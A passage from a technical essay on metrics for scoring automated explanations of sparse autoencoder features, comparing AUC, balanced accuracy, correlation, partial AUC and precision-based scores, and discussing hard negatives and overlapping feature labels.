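as unsafe. When two chatbots differ by Δ*x*, the measured difference is (*H* − *F*)Δ*x*, or *J*Δ*x*. A judge with a *J* of 0.6 therefore shrinks every true difference to 60% of its size. The same argument applies to anyone who uses an explanation to estimate how much more often a feature is active in one body of text than in another.

Collot and colleagues tested the idea in 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five chatbots. They selected judges by their results on 800 labelled examples. Using balanced accuracy, they selected the judge that would rank the chatbots best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

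These results support balanced accuracy for comparing frequencies, but a judge's usefulness also depends on the random variation in *y*, which *J* doesn't measure. The standard deviation of that variation is proportional to √[*y*(1 − *y*)]. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of the answers are positive. Judge A has a hit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, while judge B has a hit rate of 20% and no false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer A because its *J* is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But A marks 7% of the answers as positive and B marks 4%, so B's measurements are less noisy. Dividing *J* by √[*y*(1 − *y*)] gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so A would need about a third more answers to detect the same small difference. In their other example, where 8.3% of the answers are positive, the judge with the higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49) has almost no advantage by this measure.

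Choosing a threshold by maximising *J* also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that judgement depends on the base rate, as Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. The expected loss per passage is the loss from a miss times π(1 − *H*), plus the loss from a false alarm times (1 − π)*F*. Maximising *H* − *F* minimises this total only if a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 4 for the feature active on 20% of passages and 999 for the feature active on 0.1%, which few people searching for examples of a rare feature would accept.

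### When the two rates change as well

We can use Bayes' rule to apply *H* and *F* from one population to another only if both rates are the same in the two populations. In medicine they often differ. False-alarm rates tend to be higher where a disease is more common, and hit rates often are too. For a single test, either rate can differ by as much as 40 percentage points between the study with the lowest prevalence and the study with the highest. Places where a disease is common also tend to have more severe cases, which are easier to detect, and more healthy people with similar symptoms. These differences, rather than prevalence itself, probably change the rates, since adding sick people to a study does not change the test results of the healthy people.

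*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows how this can happen when a disease is defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait, as diabetes is by blood sugar. If the average of the trait rises in a population, more people cross the cutoff, and more of those still below it are close to it. In the paper's calculations, the hit rate and the share of healthy people correctly rejected each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed by a factor of ten.

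Features fit this description because researchers count a feature as active when its activation exceeds a cutoff, usually zero. For example, sports news contains more passages that activate a feature for positions in American football than general web text does, but also more near misses, such as passages about rugby. Suppose the hit rate is 90% on both, the false-alarm rate is 5% on sports news and 0.5% on web text, and the feature is active on 0.1% of web passages. A researcher who combined the web base rate with the false-alarm rate from sports news would predict a precision of 0.018 on web text, where the real precision would be 0.15. Choosing hard negatives for a test raises the false-alarm rate in the same way, so applying Bayes' rule to the result would not give the precision on natural text.

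The base rate also depends on how the researcher splits the text into passages, since a single active token makes a whole passage count as activating. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, it will be active on 3% of 32-token passages and 12% of 128-token passages. Real activations tend to cluster, which lowers these percentages, but longer passages will still have a higher base rate. Researchers who report precision therefore need to state both the source and the length of the passages.

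### Matching the measure to the question

To compare an explainer's performance on two sets of features, a researcher should use a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. AUC is the best candidate when the scorer gives graded answers, because balanced accuracy, *J* and the likelihood ratios all change with the criterion. To judge how far to trust an explanation when reading or searching a particular body of text, the researcher should use precision at that text's base rate, and a low value for a rare feature is then a real limitation. The area under the precision-recall curve suits a search that will examine only the highest-ranked passages. Comparing either of these measures across features is fairer at a fixed reference base rate than at each feature's own, as long as the test includes enough non-activating passages to measure a very small false-alarm rate.

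## Does the area under the ROC curve catch over-broad explanations of rare features?

AUC doesn't depend on how common a feature is, which makes it suitable for comparing features. For the same reason, it can barely distinguish a good explanation of a rare feature from one that is far too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the programming language Dart, which Neuronpedia had explained as web development instructions. When a model wrote texts from that explanation, none of them activated the feature.

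Suppose one passage in 100,000 is about Dart and one in 1,000 is about web development, Dart included. A scorer that applies the explanation faithfully flags every Dart passage and about 0.1% of the others. Its AUC is 0.9995, although 99% of the passages it flags are not about Dart.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this weakness into a formal test, which AUC and balanced accuracy both failed. They advise against relying on either metric alone.

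### Explanations as lists of labels

Their framework, NeuronEval, scores an explanation by comparing two vectors over a set of inputs, such as images or passages. The activation vector *a* records how strongly the neuron or feature responds to each input, and the concept vector *c* records whether the explanation applies to it. The score can be any function that measures how well *a* and *c* match. The labels in *c* can come from an annotated dataset, from people or from a model. In a detection test, they are the scorer's answers. Evaluations from 19 studies fit this scheme despite looking very different, so 18 measures could be compared on equal terms.

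In a small example of what can go wrong, a "pets" neuron is tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the paper's scores for four explanations and adds balanced accuracy.

| Explanation | Hit rate | Precision | Intersection over union | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
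| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hit rate can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Intersection over union is highest only for the correct explanation. Balanced accuracy is too, but only because half of the images show pets. If we add 994 images without animals, "animal" still has a precision and an intersection over union of 0.5. But its false-alarm rate drops from 3 in 3 to 3 in 997, which raises its balanced accuracy to 0.998.

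### The Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test

Both tests corrupt the correct labels for a neuron. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s so that the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should score the corrupted labels lower than the correct ones.

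Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001. A measure passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. Of the eight settings with real neurons, six involved image models, including two trained to recognise attributes of birds, and two used the outputs of GPT-2 models that predict the 500 most common tokens. The simulated neurons matched a concept perfectly and were active on between 0.01% and 49.9% of inputs.

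The table shows the share of cases in which the score dropped, for 11 of the 18 measures.

| Measure | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Precision-recall area | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | Pass |
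| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% | Fail |
| Hit rate | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | Fail |

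Only measures in the first five rows passed, although two of the others gave mixed results. Cosine similarity passed, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can drastically change the similarity score, so the paper recommends correlation instead.

AUC and balanced accuracy worked better on the bird attributes, each of which was present in at least 5% of images, than on the GPT-2 neurons. On the bird attributes, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for every neuron and AUC for at least 91% of them. On the GPT-2 neurons, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for fewer than 10% and AUC for fewer than half. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from measures that handle rare concepts badly.

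### Why the drop disappears

The simulated neurons are simple enough to work out by hand. Let a neuron be active on a share π of *n* inputs. The correct labels give a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. Doubling the labels adds π*n* of them, all on the (1 − π)*n* inputs where the neuron is inactive. The hit rate stays at 1, and the false-alarm rate becomes

*F* = π/(1 − π).

Balanced accuracy is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, so it falls by

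π/[2(1 − π)].

Precision falls from 1 to one half for any π, because half of the yes labels are wrong. AUC offers no advantage over balanced accuracy here, since the two are equal when the labels are only yes or no.

The paper's appendix derives the same formula for balanced accuracy and reports simulations with 500,000 inputs each.

| Base rate | Drop in balanced accuracy, formula | Drop in balanced accuracy, simulated | Drop in AUC, simulated | Drop in precision, formula |
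|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.4980 | 0.4980 | 0.7562 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.0556 | 0.0556 | 0.0844 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0077 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The simulated values for balanced accuracy agree with the formula, but those for AUC are about 1.5 times as large as they should be. Under the paper's definition of AUC, the two columns should match. A drop of 0.7562 would leave an AUC of 0.24, which is worse than guessing and impossible when every activating input has the highest label. The error doesn't change the test's result, because at a base rate of 0.1% both 0.0005 and 0.0008 are below the threshold of 0.001.

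By the formula, balanced accuracy and AUC do not detect the doubling of labels when a feature is active on less than about 0.2% of inputs. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are rarer than that. Small autoencoders can have more frequent features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 4,096 features on a 70-million-parameter model, and the median feature was active on about 1% of tokens in one group and at least 2.5% in another. At those rates, doubling the labels would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.005 to 0.013, which is enough for the metric to pass the test but is easy to overlook.

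Correlation passes because it depends partly on precision. For yes-or-no labels, the square of the correlation is the product of two differences. The first is *J*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The second is precision minus the share of inputs labelled no on which the feature is active. When the feature is rare and the number of yes labels is doubled, *J* stays close to 1 but the second difference falls to 0.5, so the correlation falls from 1 to √0.5, or about 0.71.

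### When the sample hides the extra labels

Correlation passes when it is computed on all inputs or a uniform sample of them, but fails under top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used for its simulation scores. In this method, half of the sample consists of the inputs with the strongest activations, and the other half is random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each.

This failure also follows from a short calculation. A random input has an extra label with probability π, so the chance of at least one extra label among the 25 random inputs is 1 − (1 − π)²⁵. That is 93% at a base rate of 10%, 22% at 1% and 2.5% at 0.1%. In the paper's simulations, the correlation dropped in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs at these rates. In nearly all the other runs, the sample contained no extra label, so the spoiled labels were identical to the correct ones and no measure could have distinguished them.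 The broad explanation of the "stop" feature went undetected for the same reason.

Many detection tests have this problem whatever measure they use. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) calculates balanced accuracy from 50 activating examples and a set of random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates AUC from up to 50 activating and 50 random inactive examples. For a feature with a base rate of 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that 50 random examples include at least one extra label. Replacing AUC with F1 would not help in the other 95% of cases. The second paper also uses up to 50 inactive examples on which a similar feature fires, which are much more likely to expose an over-broad explanation.

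Researchers can oversample activating inputs without this bias if they reweight the samples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, weight each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by the probability with which they drew it. They draw images according to the neuron's activation and a model's guess about whether the explanation applies, so an image that seems to fit the explanation is more likely to appear than one that doesn't, even if the neuron is inactive on both. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the correlation equally well.

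### Is a small drop a failure?

AUC still ranks the two explanations correctly, since 0.9995 is less than 1. It fails the test because the drop is smaller than the chosen threshold of 0.001. A lower threshold can change the result. On the output neurons of one image classifier, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.001 for 23% of neurons, but by more than 0.0001 for almost 100%, so balanced accuracy would have passed on those neurons with a threshold of 0.0001.

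The 90% rule is also a choice, and it applies to averages over settings. F1 passed the Missing Labels Test with an average of 94%, even though its score dropped for only 57% of the output neurons of a model trained to recognise places.

Oikarinen and colleagues answer the first point with a stricter definition that has no fixed threshold. A measure passes if its score always drops by at least some minimum amount, however small, that stays the same no matter how rare the feature is. Balanced accuracy fails because its drop shrinks towards zero with π, so lowering a fixed threshold would only move the problem to rarer features.

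However, this definition rules out much more than AUC and balanced accuracy. As π approaches zero, the spoiled labels' false-alarm rate also approaches zero, while their hit rate stays at 1, so the two rates no longer distinguish the over-broad explanation from a perfect one. Any score that depends only on *H* and *F*, has a fixed maximum and doesn't jump at that maximum therefore fails the stricter test. The test effectively requires the score to include the base rate, and such a score can't compare features of different frequencies without adjustment.

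Correlation depends on how often a feature is active. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, correlation is 0.82 for a feature active on 20% of passages but 0.12 for one active on 0.1%, even though the scorer does equally well on both. Using a common reference base rate, as in the calibrated measures of Siblini and colleagues, makes the features comparable, but the reference must be low to penalize over-broad explanations. For a feature with a base rate of 0.1%, doubling the number of passages labeled active lowers calibrated F1 from 1 to 0.67 if the reference is also 0.1%, but only to 0.9995, the same value as AUC, if the reference is 50%.

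The positive likelihood ratio *H*/*F* avoids the dilemma because it has no maximum. If the false-alarm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% while the hit rate stays at 90%, the ratio halves from 900 to 450, whatever the base rate, while balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005. A measure can therefore show the difference without depending on the base rate, as long as it compares false-alarm rates by division rather than subtraction. However, the ratio depends on the scorer's criterion and becomes infinite when a test produces no false alarms.

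### Random labels and real mistakes

Real over-broad explanations add related labels rather than random ones. For example, "animals" adds cats and horses to dogs. To see whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each of 1,000 image classes, they used the smallest category that contains it.

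The paper describes the results with random labels and real categories as essentially identical, and the same measures did pass and fail in both. But balanced accuracy dropped for 0% of neurons with random labels and 65% with real categories, while AUC dropped for 17% and 52%. A likely reason is that many of the categories more than double the number of labels. If each class makes up 0.1% of the images, a category of three classes gives a false-alarm rate of 2/999, which lowers balanced accuracy by just over 0.001. A category of two classes lowers it by too little to count as a drop. We can therefore learn little about the measures from the improvement, since the drop can still be tiny.

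The kind of mistake matters more when the scorer gives graded answers. The Extra Labels Test gives wrongly labelled inputs the same label as correct ones, which puts all the mistakes at the top of the ranking, where they lower the precision-recall area most. But a scorer might rate a cat passage a little lower than a dog passage when a dog feature is explained as "animals". AUC and the precision-recall area would then both be higher than in the test, and the explanation would mislead people less if they read only the highest-rated passages.

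The tests also assume perfect labels, and the measures that pass can lose most of their advantage without them. Crowd workers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* answered wrongly about 13% of the time. If a scorer made errors at that rate on a feature with a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.67% of its yes answers would be right, even with a perfect explanation. Doubling the breadth of the explanation would lower this only to 0.66%, because the scorer's own false alarms would outnumber those caused by the explanation by more than a hundred to one. The correlation for the perfect explanation would be about 0.07. A test can therefore reveal over-broad explanations of rare features only if it uses a suitable measure and a scorer whose own false-alarm rate is not much higher than the feature's base rate.

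Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduce the noise in crowd workers' ratings by combining several ratings with Bayes' rule. They start from a low prior probability that the concept is present, or from a cheap model's estimate, so that one mistaken yes has less influence. Using the model's estimate gave about the same accuracy as other ways of combining ratings, at a fifth of the cost. The result then also depends partly on the model's estimate of whether the explanation fits.

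### Looking only at the left end of the curve

AUC hides over-broad explanations of rare features because it averages over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, and only those near 0 matter for a rare feature. A partial AUC measures only the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and some limit *u*, and dividing it by *u* gives a score with a maximum of 1. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* explains that a partial area can be read as a probability involving only part of the non-activating group. Here the score is the chance that a random activating passage gets more evidence than a random passage from the top share *u* of non-activating passages, ranked by evidence.

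Guessing gives *u*/2 on this scale, so the chance level changes with the limit. The software package *pROC* offers a correction by McClish that sets guessing to 0.5 and a perfect curve to 1 for any range:

½[1 + (area − min)/(max − min)],

where min is the area under the diagonal over the same range and max is the area under a perfect curve.

The limit can affect the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's analysis of CT scans that one person read with and without the patients' clinical histories. The two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

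Another option is to plot the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%. Chemists use the area under this curve, called logAUC, to judge programs that search large collections of molecules for potential drugs, because they can test only the top-ranked few. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the area would be infinite without a lower limit on the range, as *Deep Learning for Virtual Screening* (2020) points out. *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* uses the range from 0.001 to 0.1, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.0215. *Enrichment Score* (2022) criticises logAUC because the score for guessing depends on the chosen limit, which makes results hard to interpret.

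The table shows these measures for the Extra Labels Test. With doubled labels, the ROC curve rises in a straight line from the origin to a hit rate of 1 at *F* = π/(1 − π), then stays flat. Correct labels would score 1 on every measure.

| Score with doubled labels | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |
| Partial AUC up to 0.01, divided by 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
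| Partial AUC up to the base rate, divided by the base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| logAUC from 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A fixed limit of 0.01 works well for features active on 1% of passages but poorly for much rarer ones. LogAUC covers a wider range of base rates, but its lower limit must be well below the base rate of the rarest feature. The chemists' range, which starts at 0.001, would give a score of almost exactly 1 at a base rate of 0.1%. Only the partial AUC with a limit that follows the base rate shows the same drop for every feature. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) similarly ties the limit to each dataset's imbalance. Setting the limit this way makes the score depend on the base rate again, which is necessary to keep the drop from disappearing.

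All these measures need many more non-activating passages than detection tests normally include. With 50, the lowest false-alarm rate above zero is 2%, so a partial AUC up to a false-alarm rate of 1% depends entirely on how many activating passages are rated above the highest-rated non-activating one. With 5,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to five passages, so a score based on it is still noisy.

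Chemists disagree about whether the extra noise is worth it. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* defends the full AUC because it uses all the data. The paper argues that AUC averaged over many searches estimates performance at the top of the list better than measures designed for that purpose, although the AUC from a single search can mislead. *TopU-LBVS* (2026), a benchmark, reports AUC only as a secondary measure because AUC can stay high when a program finds few active molecules near the top of its list.

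For over-broad explanations, the second position seems stronger. Averaging helps if the curves have different irregularities that cancel out. An over-broad explanation of a rare feature produces a specific irregularity, in which a small group of non-activating passages has as much evidence as the activating ones and the other non-activating passages have almost none. If an explainer tends to leave out context, many of its explanations will produce this irregularity, and averaging over features will not remove it.

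### What remains of the case for AUC

The tests show that an explanation of a rare feature can have a high AUC or balanced accuracy on random text and still be too broad. The Dart example would score 0.9995 on either measure. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC for the same reason in a setting where the share of wrong yes answers must stay low. It favors measuring the highest hit rate possible while that share stays below a limit, which suits anyone who wants to use an explanation to search for a rare feature.

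The tests don't show that AUC is a bad measure of sensitivity, because they don't vary the scorer's criterion, which is how readily it says yes. Of the five measures that pass, F1, intersection over union and cosine similarity would change if the scorer said yes more readily, and so would correlation when the answers are yes or no. Of the five, only the area under the precision-recall curve is determined entirely by the order of the passages and the base rate.

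A researcher who wants to compare features and also catch over-broad explanations needs both AUC and a precision-based score. The test set needs enough non-activating passages to include some that the explanation wrongly covers.

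## Which non-activating examples should the scorer be shown?

A false-alarm rate depends on which non-activating passages are in the test, as well as on the scorer and the explanation. In the earlier "stop" example, 1,000 of a million passages contain the word, and 100 of those activate the feature. A scorer that faithfully applies the explanation "the word 'stop'" raises false alarms on the other 900. That is 0.09% of all non-activating passages, but 100% of the non-activating passages that contain "stop". Both rates are correct, but a random sample of non-activating text estimates the first, while hard negatives estimate the second.

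### Clear cases and healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the same problem for medical tests in 1978, and it became known as spectrum bias. A study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if its patients, or the healthy people it compares them with, cover too narrow a range. A blood test might easily tell people with advanced lung tumours from healthy students but fail to tell people with early tumours from people with bronchitis, which is what a doctor needs it to do.

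The risk is greatest in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately. UCSF's teaching text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999). Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a true hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling this to 48 would make the rates look like 87% and 13%. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), a later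 analysis of 487 studies, estimated that odds ratios were 4.9 times as high when severe cases were compared with healthy controls, but the interval of 0.6 to 37.3 is too wide to settle the size of the effect.

A detection test that compares top-activating passages with random text has a case-control design. The researcher samples the two groups separately, taking the clearest examples for the activating group and filling the other mostly with passages unrelated to the feature. Sampling activating passages from the whole range of activation, as Paulo and colleagues did, corrects only the activating group.

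The comparison is less exact for the second group, because random passages represent natural text, but healthy volunteers don't represent the people a doctor tests, most of whom have symptoms. With enough random passages, a researcher could measure the false-alarm rate on natural text without bias. But people mainly need an explanation of a feature for harmful requests to predict whether it is active on borderline requests, rather than on a cake recipe, and a random sample contains hardly any borderline requests.

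### Passages on which a similar feature is active

One way to find near misses is to use the autoencoder's other features. Each feature has a decoder direction, the column of the matrix *D* that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Features with similar directions often respond to similar text, so passages that activate one are plausible hard negatives for the other.

In 2024, EleutherAI tried using passages that activate similar features as counterexamples, because random ones were "a weak signal for precision". The group left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for similar features being active together. A passage that also activates the feature being explained is not a counterexample, so researchers have to check each one.

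*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports results for both random and hard negatives. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each explained features and scored the other's explanations. Each passage's score was the log-odds of Yes over No, so calculating AUC didn't require a threshold. The hard negatives were passages on which the explained feature was inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The table gives the mean AUC for 100 randomly chosen features of a standard autoencoder on each model.

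| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
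| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Averaged over the eight models, AUC fell from 0.79 on random negatives to 0.68 on hard negatives with Qwen explaining, and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral explaining. Guessing gives 0.5, so hard negatives removed between 30% and 40% of the margin over guessing. They also removed the difference between the two pairings of explainer and scorer. With Qwen explaining, Gemma-2-9B had the highest AUC of the eight models on random negatives but a middling one on hard negatives.

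The choice of negatives can also affect whether a new kind of autoencoder looks like an improvement. The paper proposes removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a model's activity before training the autoencoder. When Mistral wrote the explanations, this raised the AUC for Qwen-2.5-7B's 100 most important features from 0.586 to 0.699 on random negatives, but on hard negatives the AUC went from 0.625 to 0.621. The pattern was the same for GPT-2. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the AUC rose on hard negatives too for both models, from 0.411 to 0.633 for GPT-2. The paper gives margins of error only for random negatives, so the smaller differences on hard negatives may be noise.

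GPT-2's 0.411 is below 0.5, which means the scorer usually found more evidence in the similar features' passages than in the feature's own, and changing the criterion could not fix this.

### Passages with similar meaning

The autoencoder may have no feature that responds to the near misses. For example, it might have a feature for "stop" after "don't" but none for other uses of "stop". In that case, a researcher can use an embedding model to find passages that resemble the activating ones. The model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages closest to the activating ones can serve as hard negatives if the feature is inactive on them.

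In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find close negative sentences. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features that respond to several unrelated things. They report that the closer negatives falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also propose explanations made of separate components, which an explainer revises step by step in a branching search.

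The embedding determines which passages count as close. Embeddings mostly capture what a passage is about, so they would probably find good near misses for a feature that responds to a topic. They may do worse for a feature that depends on one word and its grammar. For example, "don't stop" in a song lyric and "bus stop" in a timetable have little meaning in common, so a plain text search for "stop" would find the second passage more reliably than an embedding search would.

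### Passages written to fit the explanation

An alternative to searching for near misses is to ask a language model to write passages that fit the explanation and check whether they activate the feature, as in EleutherAI's generation test.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turned the idea into a score called Clarity. They compare the feature's activations on the written passages with its activations on passages drawn at random from natural text, and calculate

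Clarity = |2*A* − 1|,

where *A* is the chance that a written passage activates the feature more strongly than a natural one. *A* is an AUC, but the roles are reversed: the feature's activation is the evidence, and the explanation decides which passages count as positive. Clarity is 0 if the feature doesn't separate the two groups and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that are less active when the concept is present.

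FADE has two further scores, Responsiveness and Purity, for how well activations match an explanation. For both, a language model rates how clearly natural passages express the concept, and Puri and colleagues discard the ambiguous ones. Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to the remaining passages, and Purity is the average precision when those passages are ranked by activation.

Passages that a language model writes from a description can show that the description is too broad, even when natural passages do not. One feature in the paper responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored high on Responsiveness and Purity and low on Clarity. The likely reason is that researchers choose the natural passages by the feature's activation, so most of the sampled passages with "belt" contain the full expression. A language model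 asked to write about belts will write about trousers and leather, and the feature stays inactive.

This problem seems to be more common in larger autoencoders. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features from each of two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, one with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. For Neuronpedia's descriptions, mean Clarity was 0.43 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.29 in the larger, while Responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 and Purity from 0.60 to 0.56. They suggest that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for an explainer to name the exact concept.

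When a language model writes passages to fit an explanation, the share that activates the feature is a kind of precision, measured on the passages the model happens to write. This share doesn't measure how many activating passages the explanation leaves out. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" would score perfectly even though it misses "won't", because every passage that fits it activates the feature. A researcher therefore also needs the hit rate on natural activating passages.

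Puri and colleagues use natural text as the comparison group for Clarity because a language model told to avoid a concept may mention it anyway. But then only the positive group is machine-written, so a feature that responds to the style of machine-written text would have high Clarity with almost any description. Machine-written passages for other features' descriptions would make a useful second comparison group because they share that style.

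A language model can also write near misses. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) does this for features that supposedly respond to reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But the solutions also contain phrases such as "First" and "Therefore", so a feature that responds only to the phrases would pass the comparison. Passages that separate the wording from the reasoning can show which one the feature responds to.

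### When similar passages leave the feature inactive

Hard negatives can make an explanation look bad when the problem is in the feature itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using explanations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction that activated the feature. They call this fraction the feature's sensitivity, which is different from the scorer's sensitivity.

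The test covered 2,061 features from a million-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A high detection score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will respond to a new passage of the same kind.

The writing model might not have captured what mattered in the original passages, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the new passages with the originals. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 new passages that didn't activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The feature seems to respond to something that neither the language model nor the annotators identified.

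If a researcher used such passages as hard negatives, even the best explanation in ordinary words would produce false alarms on them. This limits the AUC on hard negatives by an amount that differs between features. A low score could mean either that the explainer left out a relevant context or that no short description exists. Adding the automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which suggests that explainers do leave things out. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to descriptions that are too general.

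Their results probably apply best to fairly frequent and simple features. They required at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and they excluded features that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Together, these filters removed 79% of the sampled features.

### One explanation for many features

An explanation can describe a feature accurately and still not distinguish it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

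McCann also measured how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits of information. If *n*ₐ features share label *a*, knowing the label leaves log₂ *n*ₐ bits still to find, so the average left over is

Σ (*n*ₐ/722) log₂ *n*ₐ = 2.85 bits.

The label therefore supplies 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total. The missing 2.85 bits amount to choosing among about seven features.

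These numbers may overstate the problem for features in general. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or gendered words, so the collection covers a small area of grammar in great detail. McCann acknowledges that this partly explains why the Gemma labels overlap more than the Pythia ones. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but has not measured this. Some overlap may also be harmless, since a model can represent plural nouns in several layers.

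McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether an explanation distinguishes a feature *f* from its neighbours, the *k* features most often active on the same passages. For each neighbour *g*, the scorer uses *f*'s explanation to rate pairs of passages in which the first activates *f* but not *g* and the second activates *g* but not *f*. The score is the share of pairs in which the first passage gets the higher rating, averaged over the neighbours. It is an AUC with a neighbour's passages as the negatives, so an explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a scorer that rated both passages the same would get 0 instead, which can be fixed by counting each tie as half.

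McCann hasn't run the test. The massive-activations study comes close with its hard negatives, but it finds neighbours by the similarity of their decoder directions and doesn't require the neighbour to be inactive on the positive passages.

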